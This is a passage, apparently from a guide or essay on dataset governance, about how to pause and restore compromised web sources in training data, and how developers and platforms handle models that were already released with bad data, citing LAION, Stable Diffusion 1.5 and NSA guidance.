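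If the owner altered text on purpose, as in the archive.today case, correcting the pages isn't enough, because the owner could alter them again. The source would need a new owner, or an independent check on every change, before a developer had good reason to resume using it.

Nobody seems to have tested how long a trial period should last. One complete collection is a reasonable minimum. During that time, the source should get no extra copies and no exemptions from filters, and a person should read a sample of its pages. A longer trial would give more assurance but, as the XZ Utils case showed, no guarantee.

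Whoever restores a source should also state what was checked and when. LAION describes its cleaned index as free of the bad links that its partners knew about by July 2024. If someone finds another bad link, users can tell whether the check should have caught it.

Any maintainer should be able to pause a source without approval from others, since a mistaken pause is easy to undo. Restoring the source should take two people, including someone who didn't originally approve it and isn't responsible for the dataset's deadline. They should record their reasons in the same signed log as other changes to the data. If they don't know enough to judge the content, they need outside help, such as a state water expert for the page on wells.

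It is less clear who should decide what to do about a model that people have already downloaded. In an IEEE Spectrum article, experts report that Hugging Face told them it hadn't removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, and that Civitai said it would act only on evidence of misuse. The experts want the law to make platforms remove any model known to have been trained on abuse images, and refuse to host it until someone has rebuilt it without those images.

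In less extreme cases, the NSA guidance suggests that users ask developers to certify that their models contain no known compromised data. A developer who discovers a bad source after release should correct the certificate and tell users which versions are affected, so they can decide whether to keep using them.
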